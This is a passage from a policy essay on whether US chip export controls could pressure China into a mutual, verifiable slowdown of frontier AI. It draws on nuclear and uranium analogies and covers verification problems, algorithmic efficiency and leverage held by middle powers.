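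Good intentions in Washington would not remove the dilemma, because a ban looks the same to China whatever its purpose. Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused shared the aim of containing China. The two camps do share some ideas. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of steering AI by controlling computing power, which also underlies the draft treaty.

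### Whether leverage brings China to the table

Supporters of pressure reply that China has little reason to negotiate if it can already buy what it wants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends narrow talks backed by maximum pressure, and judges that China has little willingness to make and keep firm commitments on AI safety.

Talks and pressure can happen at the same time. In the statement of 9 September, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered constructive discussions and noted that both presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI. By November Amodei was praising American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while the chip controls were still in force. But a hotline does not slow either country's progress, so it is weak evidence that China would give up progress in return for chips.

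Nuclear suppliers were most successful when they asked for little, as Canada did with Japan and the Europeans. Asking China to slow its frontier AI is closer to what Canada asked of India, and India refused.

A threat also works better with an offer attached. Under Amodei's plan, China would get no chips in return for slowing down, so American negotiators would have little to trade. Goldstein and Salib do link the pressure to a deal, but this conflicts with using denial to keep a buffer, because a state that wants a deal has to be ready to lift the ban.

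The conflict may be manageable, because the United States could let China have some chips and lose fairly little time. Selling China 900,000 H200s would shorten the period for which the United States could safely halt by only a little over two months. The United States would gain time overall if China slowed by more than that in return and let others verify it. Renting China the chips would be safer than selling them, although, as Amodei told ChinaTalk, a customer who loses access keeps any model it has already trained.

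### Whether denial uses up the leverage

A ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* considers it a legitimate question whether denial holds China back or speeds its drive for self-sufficiency by guaranteeing those chipmakers a market at home. If denial speeds that drive, US leverage shrinks a little every year.

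How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown is meant to last. Amodei accepted in February 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that "an eternity" in AI and expected the decisive period to come by 2030 at the latest. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up, and hopes that smuggling and copying will keep its models one or two years behind until then, instead of four or five.

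If that is China's plan, further denial may change its behaviour less than critics fear. China named lithography a strategic technology in 2006, sixteen years before the main American controls. But a national plan can move faster when factories have guaranteed buyers, and since 2022 Chinese factories have had more of them.

Chinese self-sufficiency in chips is therefore a minor objection to a slowdown of a year or two. It is a more serious objection to Amodei's three to five years, which end between 2029 and 2031. If enforcement stays mediocre, the AI Futures Project expects China to make its own chips in quantity not long after that.

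A chip ban on China could hardly support a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues instead make China a partner in the treaty, with its chips monitored like everyone else's. They also warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and supply bottlenecks to loosen. This favors using the leverage to get an agreement soon, before China's need for foreign chips declines.

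### Whether China would believe in the slowdown

China has no reason to slow down in return unless it believes the United States is really slowing, and American leaders have given it little reason to believe that. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Anthropic itself had argued in May that democracies must lead in AI.

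Some Chinese engineers also distrust the company. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu writes that he has to keep racing because other companies' models would destroy his career even if he stopped, and that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI openly and cheaply. American companies give much the same reason for racing, but Liu would probably not believe them if they said they had stopped.

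A slowdown is also harder to see than a ban. Chinese buyers notice at once when chips stop arriving, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Amodei considers the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They might convince the American public, but Beijing would probably want inspectors or instruments of its own, and the draft treaty supports separate checks by each country. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that need both countries' cooperation and others that one country could use alone.

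A large advantage in chips makes the promise even harder to believe. Parrack argues that a country with nine times its rival's computing power can accept a slowdown, partly because it keeps its chips. But China would see that the United States could return to full speed at any time. To reassure China, the United States would have to put some of those chips under monitoring, which would remove part of what made the slowdown acceptable.

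China also has to believe that the denial will last if it refuses a deal and end if it accepts one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says Washington could trade its controls away or enforce them strictly, but that something in between is more likely. Perry World House accuses the Trump administration of auctioning access to chips to the highest bidder. If China can hope to get chips in exchange for cash or magnets, it has less reason to slow its AI to get them. But an administration that likes deals might also be quicker to lift a ban once China agreed to one.

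Public opinion could make American restraint more believable. An October poll that josefely cites found that 64 per cent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. A law with that much support would convince China more than a company's promise. Trust between the two countries has recovered before, but slowly. Their armies fought in Korea in the early 1950s, and Congress didn't vote to give China permanent normal trade relations until 2000, whereas Amodei was talking about the next few years.

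### Software and the comparison with uranium

Unlike the uranium needed for a simple bomb, the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year. The draft treaty's limit, about a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took, shows what this means for chip controls. If better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third each year, a legal run could produce an equally good model after:

*ln(500) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 5.7 years*

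If they cut it to a tenth each year, the wait would be only 2.7 years. It could be longer, because many algorithmic improvements help most in very large training runs.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, and to enforce the restrictions with interviews and whistleblowers. Governments classified centrifuge research too late to stop it from spreading, and AI researchers have already published far more than Zippe did. Many thousands of people understand their methods. A ban on further research could still slow new discoveries, but compliance would be much harder to check than it is for a building full of chips.

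Supporters of chip controls can reply that software needs chips to run. Someone who trains a capable model on a few hundred chips cannot run a million copies of it on them, so denying a state chips limits what it can do with a model even after the methods have spread. This is a good reply to the fear of a rival economy or army run by AI. It is much weaker for a terrorist who needs only one copy, although keeping chips from terrorists was the main reason Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang gave for treating chips like fissile material.

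Uranium is a better comparison for inspection than for denial. The treaty would let data centres run existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was training new ones above the limit, much as safeguards let a country run reactors.

### Leverage over the United States

Most of the chokepoints in chipmaking lie outside the United States, so other states could in principle use them to slow American AI. If South Korea stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory and the American company Micron could not expand quickly, American chip designers would soon have less than a fifth of the world's supply. Taiwan could cut off most of the chips themselves. A Dutch export ban on EUV machines would take longer to have an effect, because chip factories would keep the machines they had.

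None of these countries leads in frontier AI, so none would give up a lead by demanding a slowdown. They would be denying supplies without having to restrain themselves. The fifth condition, that the time gained must exceed the lead given up, would hardly apply to them.

Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the United States and China on the council that would run their proposed treaty. That would give the Netherlands or Taiwan a say in a halt that Washington had already accepted. In 2025, researchers linked to the campaign group ControlAI went further and proposed that middle powers restrict trade with any state, including a superpower, that persists in building superintelligence.

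Canada's uranium cutoff of 1977 shows that a supplier can influence its allies, but Australia's cutoff had no effect on France, which had other suppliers. American developers could not easily buy elsewhere if South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands acted together, but each of those governments would have strong reasons not to take part.

One objection is that the United States can retaliate, since ASML and TSMC both rely on American parts and tools. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for their defence. American companies are the main customers for AI chips, so a ban on selling to them would cost the suppliers far more than losing China does. A country that acted alone would also lose business to competitors. Micron, for example, would gain from a South Korean ban.

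Suppliers could more easily set conditions on their help with American policy. Japan and the Netherlands showed in 2022 that they could delay American plans without banning anything. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the Biden administration wanted both countries to join its chip controls, but the talks went slowly. American officials were anxious to act before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's H100, so the United States went first, and the two allies followed in 2023.

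A government in that position could ask for restraint in return for its help. The Netherlands, for instance, might agree to stop servicing machines in China only if the United States passed binding limits on its own frontier AI. Washington might refuse and rely on threats, as the MATCH Act does. If Washington accepted, China would have somewhat more reason to believe in the slowdown, because the Dutch would be giving up sales in exchange and would want proof that it was real.
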